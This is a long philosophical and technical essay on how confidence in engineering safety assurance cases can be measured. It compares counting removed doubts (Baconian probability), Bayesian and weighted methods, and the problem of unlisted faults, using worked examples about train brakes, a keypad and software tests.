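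Cohen avoided this difficulty by treating the size of a sample separately from its variety. On his view, a larger sample gives more statistical confidence in an estimate, but the grade of inductive support rises only when the estimate still holds as the relevant variables change. The extra 15,000 tests therefore add statistical confidence even if they vary none of those variables.

A more obvious objection is that a surprising success seems to count as evidence by itself. In *Hume's Problem*, Howson describes the intuition that physical theories could hardly predict some quantities to many decimal places without being true. Similarly, suppose engineers calculate that a train will stop on a wet track in 843 metres, and in a test it stops within a metre of that distance. Most people would then trust the calculation more, even if they had never listed any doubts about it.

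However, the result is impressive only because a wrong calculation would probably have missed. If a wrong calculation could have been out by up to 100 metres in either direction, with every error equally likely, it would have come within a metre only 1% of the time. The test therefore removes much of the doubt about whether the engineers understand wet rails. If they had predicted only that the train would stop within two kilometres, almost any calculation would have passed, and the success would have removed almost no doubt.

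The surprising result also does not rule out errors that make no difference to that particular stop. If the pads were fresh, a calculation based on a badly mistaken account of pad wear could still have given 843 metres. The test therefore gives no reason to trust the calculation for a train with old pads, however precise the result.

Eliminative induction can therefore explain why surprising successes matter, but the stop at 843 metres was already evidence before anyone worked out which errors it ruled out. Engineers need that analysis to know how far they can rely on the result.

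### When to stop

Each answer in the keypad case raises another question. For example, if the review followed accepted practices, someone can still ask how well the reviewers knew those practices and who checked. Goodenough and colleagues accept that in principle this can go on forever. Their practical rule is to stop when a point is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible and more argument would add no confidence. A shaded circle on the map shows where the engineers have stopped. In the keypad case, one follows the claim that the review met accepted practices.

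Sometimes an inference rule is true by definition, so no undercutting doubt is possible. In the program with four blocks, for example, the engineers infer that no block contains an egregious error if every block has run successfully at least once. In a later version of the method, which Graydon describes, engineers mark such a rule "OK". They use "assumed OK" where they have only judged that raising another doubt would be unproductive.

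That judgement can be wrong, and reviewers can challenge it. A reviewer might think, for instance, that the accepted practices suit office software better than a device that nurses use at three in the morning. She can reopen the argument at the shaded circle, add her doubt to the map and ask the engineers for evidence against it.

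## Can confidence be measured by counting the doubts removed?

When a reviewer adds a new doubt to the keypad map, its score changes from 4|6 to 4|7, even though the keypad hasn't changed. That makes sense if the score describes how much the engineers have checked, but it would be odd if the score described how likely the keypad is to be safe.

Goodenough and colleagues intend the first reading. They call the score a Baconian probability and write it as i|n, meaning that engineers have identified n reasons to doubt a claim and removed i of them. A score of 0|n means only that nobody has removed any doubts yet. The claim may well be true, whereas an ordinary probability of zero would mean that it was impossible. A score of n|n means that no identified doubt remains, but the claim is still not certain, because someone may later think of another doubt.

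A score of 2|4 means that the engineers have removed two of four doubts and two remain. It is not a fraction equal to one half, because reducing it to 1|2 would erase one removed doubt and one remaining doubt from the record.

### One test, two scores

The single test ruled out egregious errors in blocks 1, 2 and 4 of the four-block program, so the score is 3|4. The engineers could equally have counted paths. The program has two paths from start to finish, and the test followed one, so the score would then be 1|2.

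Whether engineers count blocks or paths, one doubt remains, about block 3, which nobody has run. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that scores from differently built arguments are not comparable, and that 3|4 is no better than 1|2 here. But the two counts leave the same number of open doubts partly by luck. Before the test, counting blocks gave four open doubts and counting paths gave two. The number of open doubts can therefore depend on how engineers divide up the problem, just as the ratio does.

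Goodenough and colleagues justify such a score by comparing it with ordinary probability. If each block has one chance in 1,000 of containing an egregious error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before any test. After the test, only block 3 is in doubt, and the probability is 0.999. This looks like little progress, whereas the move from 0|4 to 3|4 makes clear why confidence should increase.

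The contrast is weaker than it seems, because the test has cut the probability of an error from 0.4% to 0.1% and so removed three-quarters of the doubt on either measure. The two measures give different results when some blocks are more likely than others to contain an error. If a trainee wrote block 3 in a hurry, and it has a 10% chance of containing an egregious error, the score is still 3|4, but the test lowers the probability of an error only from about 10.3% to 10%.

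### Ranks and counts

Cohen also wrote i|n, but he used it as a rank. Graydon points out that Cohen's tests are specific to one class of hypotheses, ordered by importance, and cumulative. A generalisation that has passed test 3 has therefore passed everything that a rival at test 2 has passed, and more. It has better support, but the ranks do not show how much better.

Cohen considered counting trials instead but rejected the idea, partly because some variables are much better than others at exposing false generalisations. In research on whether a drug is toxic, for instance, a patient's medical history may matter more than whether she is pregnant. He also saw no basis for comparing grades of support between fields. A claim about plumage that passes the fourth test in its field need not have the same degree of support as a claim about drugs that passes the fourth test in its field.

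Goodenough and colleagues drop all three conditions and count. To show what can go wrong, Graydon imagines a claim that some software meets a safety requirement, with test results as the evidence. He gives two reasons for doubt:

- The testers may have tested the wrong version of the software.
- Random bit flips in a computer's memory may have corrupted the test report while someone was writing it.

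Bit flips are possible, but so unlikely to cause an unnoticed error that some readers would find the doubt absurd. Yet an engineer who rules out only the bit flips scores 1|2, the same as a colleague who rules out only the wrong version. If the list includes another far-fetched doubt and the first engineer rules that out too, she scores 2|3 and her colleague scores 1|3, even though her argument is much weaker.

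### Adding scores along an argument

Goodenough and colleagues add the scores for the parts of an assurance argument. In the four-block program, the blocks score 3|4. The engineers also have three doubts about the test itself: the check that declared it a success may be faulty, the tested program may not be the current one, and the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. They haven't yet removed any of these, so this part scores 0|3. A further doubt, about the inference rule, disappears because the rule is true by definition, which adds 1|1. The total is 4|8. If the same doubt appears in two branches of an argument, the engineers count it once.

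This sum treats the eight doubts as separate, but some depend on others. If the test was run on an old version of the program, it cleared none of the blocks in the current one. Three of the four doubts the engineers counted as removed would then return, and only the doubt about the inference rule would stay removed.

Schum's work on witnesses might seem to justify adding scores. He treated the three doubts about a witness as steps in a chain from her testimony to the event, each with its own list of questions. Suppose a lawyer gets satisfactory answers to 4 of 6 questions about her honesty, 3 of 5 about whether she believes what her senses told her, and 2 of 4 about her eyesight. The total number of unanswered questions is two after the first step, four after the second and six after the third. Schum used this running total to explain why a longer chain of inference gives weaker support to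 its conclusion. In an earlier version, he wrote the combined grade as a sum, which included one extra point per step for the benefit of the doubt. Adding that point to both the score and the maximum at each step would give 12 out of 18 in this example.

However, Schum also insisted several times that these grades are ranks, which can't be meaningfully combined by algebra. Graydon suggests a reading that removes the conflict, in which the totals only illustrate that a higher rank goes with fewer unanswered questions, and the real comparison is made one step at a time. Suppose lawyers put the same questions, in the same order, to two witnesses. If the first ranks at least as high as the second at every step, her testimony has at least as much support. A witness with ranks of 4, 3 and 2 therefore does better than one with 3, 3 and 1. But this method doesn't settle whether she does better than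 a witness with ranks of 2, 3 and 4, whose honesty is more doubtful but whose eyesight is better, even though both sets of ranks add up to nine.

### Leaving out the trivial doubts

Goodenough and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2012, when they wrote that the score should take account of how likely or important each doubt is. In later papers, which Graydon quotes, they decided this was not essential. They reasoned that a developer would not pad a safety case with wildly unlikely hazards to take credit for removing them, and they expected the same restraint with doubts. They also advised engineers to concentrate on the remaining doubts rather than the ratio, because those doubts are the work still to do.

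Leaving out trivial doubts deals with the bit flips, but serious doubts can also differ greatly in importance. The scores can mislead even when nobody pads the list, because two honest analysts can divide the same worry into different numbers of doubts, as the blocks and paths show. Graydon allows that most doubts in real arguments may be similar enough for a count to be useful, but he knew of no study that had tested this. He recommends giving the count a different name from Cohen's ranks and telling readers that nobody has yet shown it to be valid.

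The advice to look at the remaining doubts is good, but it supports keeping a list rather than a score. An engineer who reads "nobody has run block 3" knows what to do next, but a score of "3|4" doesn't identify the remaining doubt.

### From counts to curves

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, turned the counts into probabilities. They used a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the values from 0 to 1, and set its two shape parameters, α and β, to the number of doubts removed and the number still open. The mean of the curve is α / (α + β), and they take its width as a measure of uncertainty. Scores of 4|5 and 8|10 both have a mean of 80%, but 8|10 gives a narrower curve, which fits the idea that engineers who have dealt with more doubts know more.

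The example is an airport X-ray scanner, which must not give anyone too much radiation. The evidence about its software scores 11|13, and the evidence about a timer that can cut off the beam scores 5|17. The combined score is 16|30, so α is 16, β is 14 and the mean is 53%.

The curves depend on how the engineers happened to count the doubts. For the same test of the four-block program, 3|4 gives a curve with a mean of 75%, while 1|2 gives a flat line with a mean of 50%. Goodenough and colleagues had warned against comparing those two scores, but the comparison is hard to avoid once both are curves on the same scale.

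If engineers with a score of 2|4 think of ten more questions and answer none of them, the score becomes 2|14, the mean drops from 50% to 14%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the curve's width, shrinks from 0.22 to 0.09. The engineers would appear far more pessimistic and far more certain only because they had thought of more things to check. Statisticians often use beta distributions to estimate an unknown rate from successes and failures in repeated trials, but an open doubt is not a failure, because it may turn out to be groundless when someone investigates it.

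Duan and colleagues accept that a doubt about how thoroughly the tests covered the software matters more than one about the paperwork. To allow for such differences, they introduce weights from 0.5 to 2, which raise the scanner's mean from 53% to 71%. But they apply the weights to whole items of evidence and whole branches of the argument, so the doubts about coverage and paperwork, which both concern the same test results, still count equally.

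Their other change is more convincing. The scanner can give too much radiation only if the software and the timer both fail, so confidence in either one should be enough. They therefore use the better branch's score, 11|13, instead of adding the two scores. Whether a weak branch should lower confidence depends on how the parts of the system work together, which counting doubts cannot reveal.

### Calculations that give implausible results

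Counting doubts is only one way to calculate confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques, including an earlier one by Duan and colleagues that started from assessors' opinions instead of counts. They tried to make each technique fail by altering its proposers' examples, and succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and they found the third's example unsuitable for the purpose.

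One technique rates the evidence for each hazard by how far it supports the claim, how far it counts against it and how much remains uncertain, then combines the ratings. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, support for the claim that the engineers had dealt with them all was 0.801. They then made the evidence about one hazard very poor, cutting its support from 0.8 to 0.05. Support for the overall claim fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, it fell to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

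In another technique, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the hazard analysis was complete. Lowering confidence in completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. An assessor who thought the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete would be very unlikely to remain 86% confident that the system was safe.

A third technique used a questionnaire to rate the record of hazards. One question was whether there was information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined that one engineer compiled the record and another checked it, and that both had a long history of incompetence. That history is information about their competence, so the correct answer is yes, and the record could earn a very high rating.

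These examples show that the calculations can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique could still be accurate enough in most cases, and they ask for experiments to find out. The best evidence they found was a study by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, in which 31 master's students assessed small arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' answers by roughly one point or less, about as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters and to test it. They also measured only agreement with the students, whose assessments may have been wrong.

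### Weighing doubts instead of counting them

In a December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that confidence should depend on the amount of doubt the engineers have removed, rather than the number of doubts. They picture all the ways a claim could be false as an area. Likelier ways take up more of it, and an unlikely one, such as a bit flip in a test report, would take up almost none. Evidence covers part of the area, and confidence grows with the share it covers.

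The calculation then depends on how the parts of an argument fit together. The table applies four of their rules to a claim with three subclaims, which an assessor holds with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
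| They deal with separate parts of the doubt, making up 50%, 30% and 20% of it | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
| They deal with the same doubt in independent ways | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

The same three figures can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the assessor's choice of rule matters at least as much as the figures. The last rule is the easiest to abuse. If testing and an automated examination of the code both rely on the same mistaken specification, they may miss the same error, and confidence should be much lower than 99.7%.

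Bloomfield and Rushby claim that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and it is easy to see why for two of them. The shares of doubt must add up to 100%, so splitting one hazard into 19 doesn't change the result as long as the assessor divides the original share among the 19 and is equally confident about each. The completeness of the hazard list is a side-claim, and the method multiplies everything else by the assessor's confidence in it. An assessor who has 0.1% confidence that the list is complete can therefore have at most 0.1% confidence in the conclusion.

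The calculation alone does not prevent masking. If 21 hazards have equal weight, and confidence is 95% for twenty of them and 5% for the last, the weighted average is still about 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring assessors to judge, before any number is calculated, that the argument is sound and every subclaim is true. A subclaim with 5% confidence should fail that test. They treat the calculation as a supplement to this judgement, useful for comparing costs or finding the weaker parts of an argument.

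Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, worry more about how people use the numbers. An assessor may struggle to say why 0.93 is enough confidence and 0.92 is not, and a manager may take 0.93 to mean that the system has a 7% chance of failing. Certus is a small programming language in which engineers express confidence in words such as "low" or "high". Each word covers a range of values and applies less towards the ends of that range. "High", for example, applies fully from 0.6 to 0.8, then gradually less until it stops applying at 0.5 and 0.9.

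For each step of the argument, the engineers write a rule for determining confidence, which readers can inspect. In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, one branch of the argument concerns unknown interactions with the car's other systems. If confidence in that branch is at least "high", confidence in the overall claim follows the other branch. Otherwise it follows the weaker of the two, so good evidence in one branch cannot mask a serious problem in the other. Under another rule, resolving a single doubt, however thoroughly, cannot raise confidence in the claim above "high" without further evidence.

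Such rules depend on the judgment of the people who write them. Certus also has a ready-made rule that averages confidence on a scale from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", with "high" at 4. If engineers used it for 21 hazards, with "high" confidence about 20 and "zero" about the last, the average would be 3.8, only slightly below "high", even though one hazard had no support. Diemert and Weber say studies still need to establish whether Certus gives trustworthy results. Graydon and Holloway had asked for the same kind of evidence nine years earlier.

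## Why can the list of doubts never be known to be complete?

Engineers can count or weigh only the doubts that someone has thought of. A claim may still be false for a reason that appears nowhere in the argument. Eliminative induction would avoid this problem only in an ideal form, which real assurance arguments can approach but never reach.

### Elimination as a proof

In its ideal form, eliminative induction is a deduction. A detective knows that one of four guests committed a murder and clears three of them, so the fourth is guilty. The philosopher John Norton, in *Science and Certainty* (1994), sorts the premises of such arguments into those that set out a universe of possibilities and those that eliminate members of it. For the train's brakes, the argument might run:

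1. Either the brakes are safe, or they fail on wet rails, or they fail with worn pads, or they fail when the power goes.
2. They do not fail on wet rails, with worn pads or when the power goes.
3. Therefore the brakes are safe.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. But Magnus (2008) points out in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference* that an elimination cannot establish its own premises. The engineers could use another elimination to show that these four possibilities are the only ones, but that elimination would also need a complete list.

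The conclusion is certain only if the list leaves nothing out, the evidence against each alternative is conclusive, and the brakes and their surroundings stay as they were when the engineers examined them. Writers of detective stories can make all this true, for example by having snow cut off the house so that no stranger could have come in. Engineers can't isolate a real system in this way, so something they haven't listed could still affect the brakes.

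A list of doubts can look complete because its scope is too narrow. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, mentions MCAS, the automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max that pushed the aircraft's nose down before two fatal crashes. As far as he knew, the MCAS software satisfied its requirements, and the flaws were in the requirements. An argument could have faultlessly ruled out every possible departure from those requirements, and the aircraft would still have been dangerous. A more careful analysis might well have found the problem, though, since Rushby thinks Boeing apparently failed to apply the industry's guidance on requirements with any diligence.

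Even a complete list can go out of date. If the railway buys pads from a new supplier, or extends the line into a colder valley, the old tests may no longer rule out worn pads or ice. The assessor who approved the brakes may still have reasoned well. Norton gives the example of scientists who find that the speed of light is constant everywhere they can measure it. If later measurements in intense gravity showed that it varied, they would have to give up their conclusion, but it would still have been reasonable given the earlier evidence.

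### Evidence raises doubts of its own

The answer to one doubt can raise another, as in the keypad case. If a reviewer questions the speed sensor used on soaked track, the engineers can produce a calibration certificate, then an audit of the laboratory that issued it, but either could be wrong too.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated, as the Bermuda case showed. Rushby recounts a standard example from philosophy in which we see someone who looks like Tom Grabit steal a book from a library. Tom's mother claims he is away on a trip and his identical twin was in the library. If she is right, what we saw does not show that Tom is a thief. But she has dementia, Tom has no brother, and he did steal the book. Someone who stopped investigating after hearing from Tom's mother would have abandoned a true belief for a bad reason. We need more evidence to find out whether a doubt is well founded.

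An endless series of questions can add up to a limited amount of doubt. If the possibility of a bad sensor adds 1% to the engineers' doubt, a bad certificate adds 0.1%, a bad audit adds 0.01%, and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.11%. This is one reason it can be sensible to stop when a further question no longer seems credible. However, the engineers must judge, without examining the remaining doubts, that they do shrink in this way. If the technician who damaged the sensor also filled in the certificate, the certificate removes very little doubt.

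Many eliminations also depend on sampled tests, and therefore on enumeration. Suppose the engineers make 200 stops on soaked track without a failure and record that they have ruled out wet rails. If the stops were independent and representative, the zero-failure bound lets them claim with 95% confidence that the brakes fail on less than about 1.5% of wet stops. That is useful, but the ideal argument requires that the brakes never fail on wet rails, which no number of stops can establish.

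Rushby accepts that tests only sample the possibilities. He calls this weakness "graduated" because engineers can reduce it by running more tests or adding a different kind of evidence. For example, automated analysis can cover every way a program might run, though only for certain kinds of error. He distinguishes graduated weakness from "noetic" defeat, in which the whole basis of the evidence is flawed. If the oracle cannot detect a failure, for instance, running more tests does not help.

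### The ceiling set by the unlisted fault

Bayesian reasoning can represent eliminations that fall short of proof. McCoy's *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* (2021) reports the philosopher James Hawthorne's argument that probabilistic reasoning generally works by elimination. Evidence can count against a hypothesis without contradicting it. If the hypothesis makes the evidence very improbable, Bayes' rule moves most of its probability to the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), also argued that Bayesians should make room for elimination. He counted removing large parts of the space of possibilities as progress, even when more than one hypothesis remains.

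To use the method on the brakes, an assessor has to make her probabilities add up to 1, so she must give some probability to the catch-all hypothesis that the brakes have a fault not on the list. Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, both start 50% confident that the brakes are safe and assume, for simplicity, that they have at most one fault. Perfect tests then rule out all three listed faults.

| Possibility | Ana, before | Ana, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
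|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes are safe | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| They fail on wet rails | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| They fail with worn pads | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| They fail when the power goes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| They have an unlisted fault | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Ana's new confidence is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 0.91, and Ben's is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15), or about 0.77. They began with the same confidence and saw the same tests, but they end up 14 percentage points apart because they disagreed about the one possibility that nobody tested.

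The tests have also made both assessors think an unlisted fault more likely than before. Ruling out the listed faults redistributes their probability among the remaining possibilities, in proportion to the probability each already had. Ana still thinks safe brakes are ten times as likely as an unlisted fault, as she did at the start, because the tests would have come out the same way in either case.

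Better tests cannot raise her confidence above 0.91. If each test had a 10% chance of missing its fault, her confidence would be about 0.84, and perfect tests would raise it by seven percentage points. She could then raise it further only by reducing the probability of the catch-all. To reach 99% confidence by eliminating the listed faults, she would have to start with a probability of about 0.005 for an unlisted fault, a tenth of the figure she chose.

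It is hard to see how Ana could justify such a figure. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) complains that Bayes' theorem needs probabilities from outside the calculation, and that the choice of these can affect the result more than the mathematics does. The problem is especially bad for the catch-all. Ana can estimate how often brakes with a wet-rail fault would pass a test on soaked track, but she can't make so definite a prediction from "some other fault". That could be grit in a valve, which might delay the first stop on a dusty morning, or a software error, which might appear only when the clocks change.

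The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a more encouraging result, in which the probability of a false hypothesis will very probably approach 0 and that of a true one will approach 1 as evidence accumulates. But as with von Frisch's bees, the evidence must distinguish between the hypotheses. Further tests for the three listed faults would not do this if brakes with some other fault would also pass them.

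One way to reduce the catch-all is to name something in it. Suppose a reviewer suggests grit in a valve, and Ben decides that 0.04 of the 0.15 he gave the catch-all belongs to grit. If a test then excludes grit, the catch-all falls to 0.11, against 0.50 for safe brakes, and his confidence rises from 0.77 to 0.82. But if the reviewer thought of grit after only ten minutes, Ben may reasonably suspect that there are more such faults than he had supposed. If he puts the catch-all back up to 0.15, his confidence returns to 0.77, even though his list is longer and he has ruled out everything on it.

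### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists face this difficulty with their best theories. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) argues that our inability to consider all the serious alternatives to a hypothesis is the most significant challenge to scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. He takes up a worry of the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever form "a strict dilemma", so that no other is imaginable (quoted in a seminar handout, Konstantinou 2022).

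Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories of the day, according to a review by Votsis. Norton mentions a case that fits this pattern, in which Hendrik Lorentz had a good explanation of why experiments could not detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. A physicist could reasonably have accepted it in 1905, but Einstein's special theory of relativity turned out to explain the same results better. Eliminating every other known theory just before Einstein published would have left Lorentz's in place, because Einstein's was not yet available to consider.

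If this has happened often enough, our present theories in fundamental areas of science probably have plausible rivals that we haven't conceived. Stanford concludes that we should use these theories as tools without believing they are true.

An engineer need not accept all of this. Stanford grants that elimination usually works in everyday life, because people can think of most of the plausible alternatives. If a lamp won't light, the trouble is almost certainly in the bulb, the switch, the wiring or the supply. A train's brakes are more like the lamp than the ether, because their parts are familiar and railways have long records of how such parts fail. But the complete system also includes software, weather and tired people, which can combine in ways that nobody has seen. Stanford's history is a reason for an engineer to take the catch-all seriously, especially for a new kind of system,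 but Ben can't use it to work out whether 0.15 is the right figure.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) replies to Stanford by disputing that history gives evidence of unconceived alternatives in particular areas of science. The harder task for realists is to show that there probably are none, and the paper argues that we may come to have evidence of this in the long run. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that whether the absence of known rivals is good evidence depends on the structure of the scientific community and on how long ago the theory appeared. McCoy also thinks that elimination needs broader evidence, including evidence about the research itself, such as a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives.

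Suppose Ben applies this idea to the brakes by hiring independent reviewers who would find an unlisted fault, if there were one, 60% of the time, and who never raise a false alarm. They find nothing, so the 0.15 falls to 0.06, and his confidence rises to 0.50 / 0.56, or about 0.89. If the reviewers had trained with the original engineers and used the same checklist, they might have had only a 10% chance of finding such a fault. The same clean report would then have raised his confidence only from 0.77 to 0.79.

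So a search for doubts can raise the ceiling, but how far depends on how good the searchers are at finding things nobody has yet thought of. Ben could count the faults the same reviewers found in earlier systems. But to work out what proportion they missed, he would need to know about all the faults in those systems, including any still undiscovered.

He could instead look at how earlier assessments turned out. If 20 systems passed the same kind of assessment and none later proved to have an unlisted fault, he could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such systems have one. This is enumerative induction over past systems, and it holds only if those systems resemble the new one and have been in use long enough for their faults to appear. A bound of 14% would hardly justify Ana's 0.05, let alone 0.005.

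### Can background facts close the list?

Norton answers that facts about a particular subject can limit the alternatives. Suppose someone has seen many black ravens and infers that all ravens are black. Hume questioned the general assumption that unobserved things resemble observed ones. Norton replaces it with the premise that ravens' biology gives them all the same colour, which biologists can investigate. If this premise is true, a single black raven rules out every other colour, including colours that nobody thought to mention.

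His most impressive example concerns the radiation from hot bodies. In 1900, Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, and his derivation assumed that energy comes in discrete steps. This did not show that the steps were real, because some theory with continuous energies might have fitted the measurements too. In 1911 and 1912, Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré ruled out that possibility. Apart from some uncontroversial details, they assumed only that the radiation consists of a great many parts exchanging energy in equilibrium. They showed that if its total energy is finite, there must be a jump in the permitted energies at zero. Their argument eliminated an infinite range of continuous theories at once, without anyone having to list them first.

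This kind of argument still depends on its general premise, but physicists could examine that premise. James Jeans tried to avoid the conclusion by denying that the radiation was in equilibrium. He could not find a theory that agreed with both the measurements and the known behaviour of electric charges, and he later became a leading supporter of quantum theory.

Engineers can sometimes close a list in a similar way. Suppose a train is travelling at 40 metres per second when the driver calls for the brakes, 1,000 metres before a signal. If the brakes take two seconds to respond and then reduce the speed by 1 metre per second every second, the train stops in

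40 × 2 + 40² / (2 × 1) = 880 metres.

The train can pass the signal only if it was going faster than 40 metres per second, the brakes took more than two seconds to respond, or they slowed the train by less than the assumed rate. Grit in a valve can cause an overrun only by delaying or weakening the brakes, so this list covers it even if nobody has thought of grit.

Making the list complete makes each item on it much harder to eliminate. "Worn pads" is a single cause, which the engineers can test in an afternoon. "Weak braking" covers every cause of weak braking, so to rule it out they must either list those causes, with no guarantee that the new list is complete, or measure a sample of stops and rely on enumerative induction.

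The move is still useful because it shows the engineers what to measure. They could fit a device that detects weak braking, whatever its cause, and applies a second set of brakes. They would no longer need to anticipate grit, but they would need to consider whether the device works and whether anything could disable both sets of brakes at once.

McCoy finds Norton's account incomplete. Norton says that the universe of possibilities must be "sufficiently large", but the evidence that eliminates some of those possibilities does not show that the universe included the truth. Norton accepts that the truth may still have been left out. When a well-made elimination fails, the mistake may be in the premise that seemed hardest to doubt. In the shift to quantum theory, for example, physicists kept their old observations of planets, electricity and magnetism but gave up a very general assumption about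 the form of the equations that govern all fundamental physical phenomena.

Norton's account also faces the regress, since the fact that limits the alternatives needs support from other facts. According to Magnus, Norton accepts this as a description of how science ordinarily works. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes a stronger answer, that the regress ends because facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. That seems right about facts, but it does not help an assessor much. The laws of motion apply to the train whether or not anyone can justify believing in them, but an assessor who relies on a fact about the brakes, such as the two-second response, needs more evidence that it is a fact. Norton's practical advice, to control inductive risk by learning more facts, is sound, but it does not remove the remaining doubt, only moves it to places where engineers can investigate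 it more easily.

### As far as anyone can imagine

Rushby asks how good a justification has to be. He borrows an example from Bertrand Russell in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Alice's belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. Rushby suggests that if her reasoning were an assurance case, an assessor would criticise it for ignoring the possibility that the clock was faulty.

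Rushby therefore asks for indefeasible justification, which means justification so thorough that no new information would change our verdict. Only someone who knew everything could be sure of meeting that standard, so he offers a more realistic version, in which we cannot imagine any such information. This version is usable, but it depends on the people applying it, and a team with little imagination could satisfy it sooner than a thorough one. As a safeguard, Rushby proposes having several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, and keeping a record of their challenges and the answers.

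He anticipates the objection that nobody can know they have thought of everything. He answers with a side-claim, which Assurance 2.0 also requires, that the engineers have found all the hazards. The evidence for this claim can include how well their method of analysis has worked in the past. He treats other hidden assumptions the same way. For example, a metal bar grows longer in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, or any of countless other things interferes. Engineers who rely on such a law must say which conditions they assume and give evidence that these are enough.

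Some philosophers would call this hubris, and Rushby concedes that they are right in the abstract, since engineers cannot be sure they have identified every necessary assumption. He would still rather engineers state the assumptions of their argument and declare that "this is where we make our stand" than admit there may be others and leave it there.

Magnus's analysis suggests that making an argument deductive cannot by itself make its conclusion better justified. Anyone can make an uncertain argument deductive by adding the premise "if the evidence is true, then so is the conclusion". The uncertainty then lies in the new premise, and an assessor has no more reason to believe the conclusion than before. Rushby's method does better because it requires evidence for the premise.

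That evidence may be incomplete, so the doubt about unlisted hazards remains. But when the claim that the list is complete is written down, a reviewer can ask how long the analysis took, who took part, and what the same method missed last time. Ana and Ben could use the answers to bring their figures of 0.05 and 0.15 closer together. Sample, in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, similarly connects unconceived alternatives with what we should expect of investigators. It matters whether engineers looked for faults, even though they can meet every reasonable expectation and still build brakes with a fault that nobody imagined.

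Rushby acknowledges that his approach assumes people can know and list the possibilities. He thinks engineers can do this when designing conventional aircraft, partly because they can make cautious choices that keep the aircraft predictable. He is less confident that the assumption holds for self-driving cars on busy roads, software produced by machine learning whose inner workings are opaque, and medical devices that staff connect to one another at a patient's bedside. For these he proposes gathering some of the evidence, and completing the argument, while the system is running. A car could then check that its surroundings still match the assumptions under which its engineers judged it safe, though it could check only the conditions that someone had thought to measure.

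## Can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

Eliminating faults one by one leaves the faults that nobody listed, and running the system for a long time can reveal some of those. A long run without failure is weak evidence that rare faults are absent, but engineers who suspect a particular fault can often test for it directly. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of evidence, but proponents of each kind disagree about how strong the evidence from a successful test is.

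### 15,000 tests or 30,000?

Goodenough and colleagues hold that if 15,000 successful tests remove the doubt about a failure rate, 30,000 give no more confidence in that rate. A statistician would trust the system more after 30,000 tests than after 15,000.

The disagreement narrows if the engineers restate the claim, and Goodenough and colleagues already recommend putting any probability inside the claim. By the zero-failure bound, 15,000 successes support a failure rate below about one in 3,250 demands at 99% confidence, and 30,000 support a rate below about one in 6,500. The lower rate is a new claim with its own doubt, which remains after the first 15,000 tests until the next 15,000 remove it. The engineers could also keep the old rate and require 99.99% statistical confidence in it.

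This reconciles the two views only partly. After 22,000 tests, the engineers have removed the doubt about a failure rate of one in 3,250 but not the doubt about one in 6,500, so their score is the same as it was after 15,000. A statistician would already accept one in 4,700. The engineers could add intermediate claims to fill the gap, but that would amount to doing statistics in small steps.

Goodenough and colleagues are still right that more tests can be a poor use of effort. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the oracle, which decides whether each test succeeded, cannot detect failures. Doubling the number of tests might cut the doubt due to luck from 1% to 0.01%, but the 5% would remain, so the engineers would do better to check the oracle.

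Another option is to report two measures. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, suggest using Bayesian probability where there is enough information, and a Baconian measure of how much of the relevant evidence has been gathered. The second idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called it the weight of evidence. The extra 15,000 tests would raise the probability but might add no weight. Reporting both measures would show when a high probability rests on a narrow set of tests, but a regulator who must accept or reject the system still has to decide how much each measure matters.

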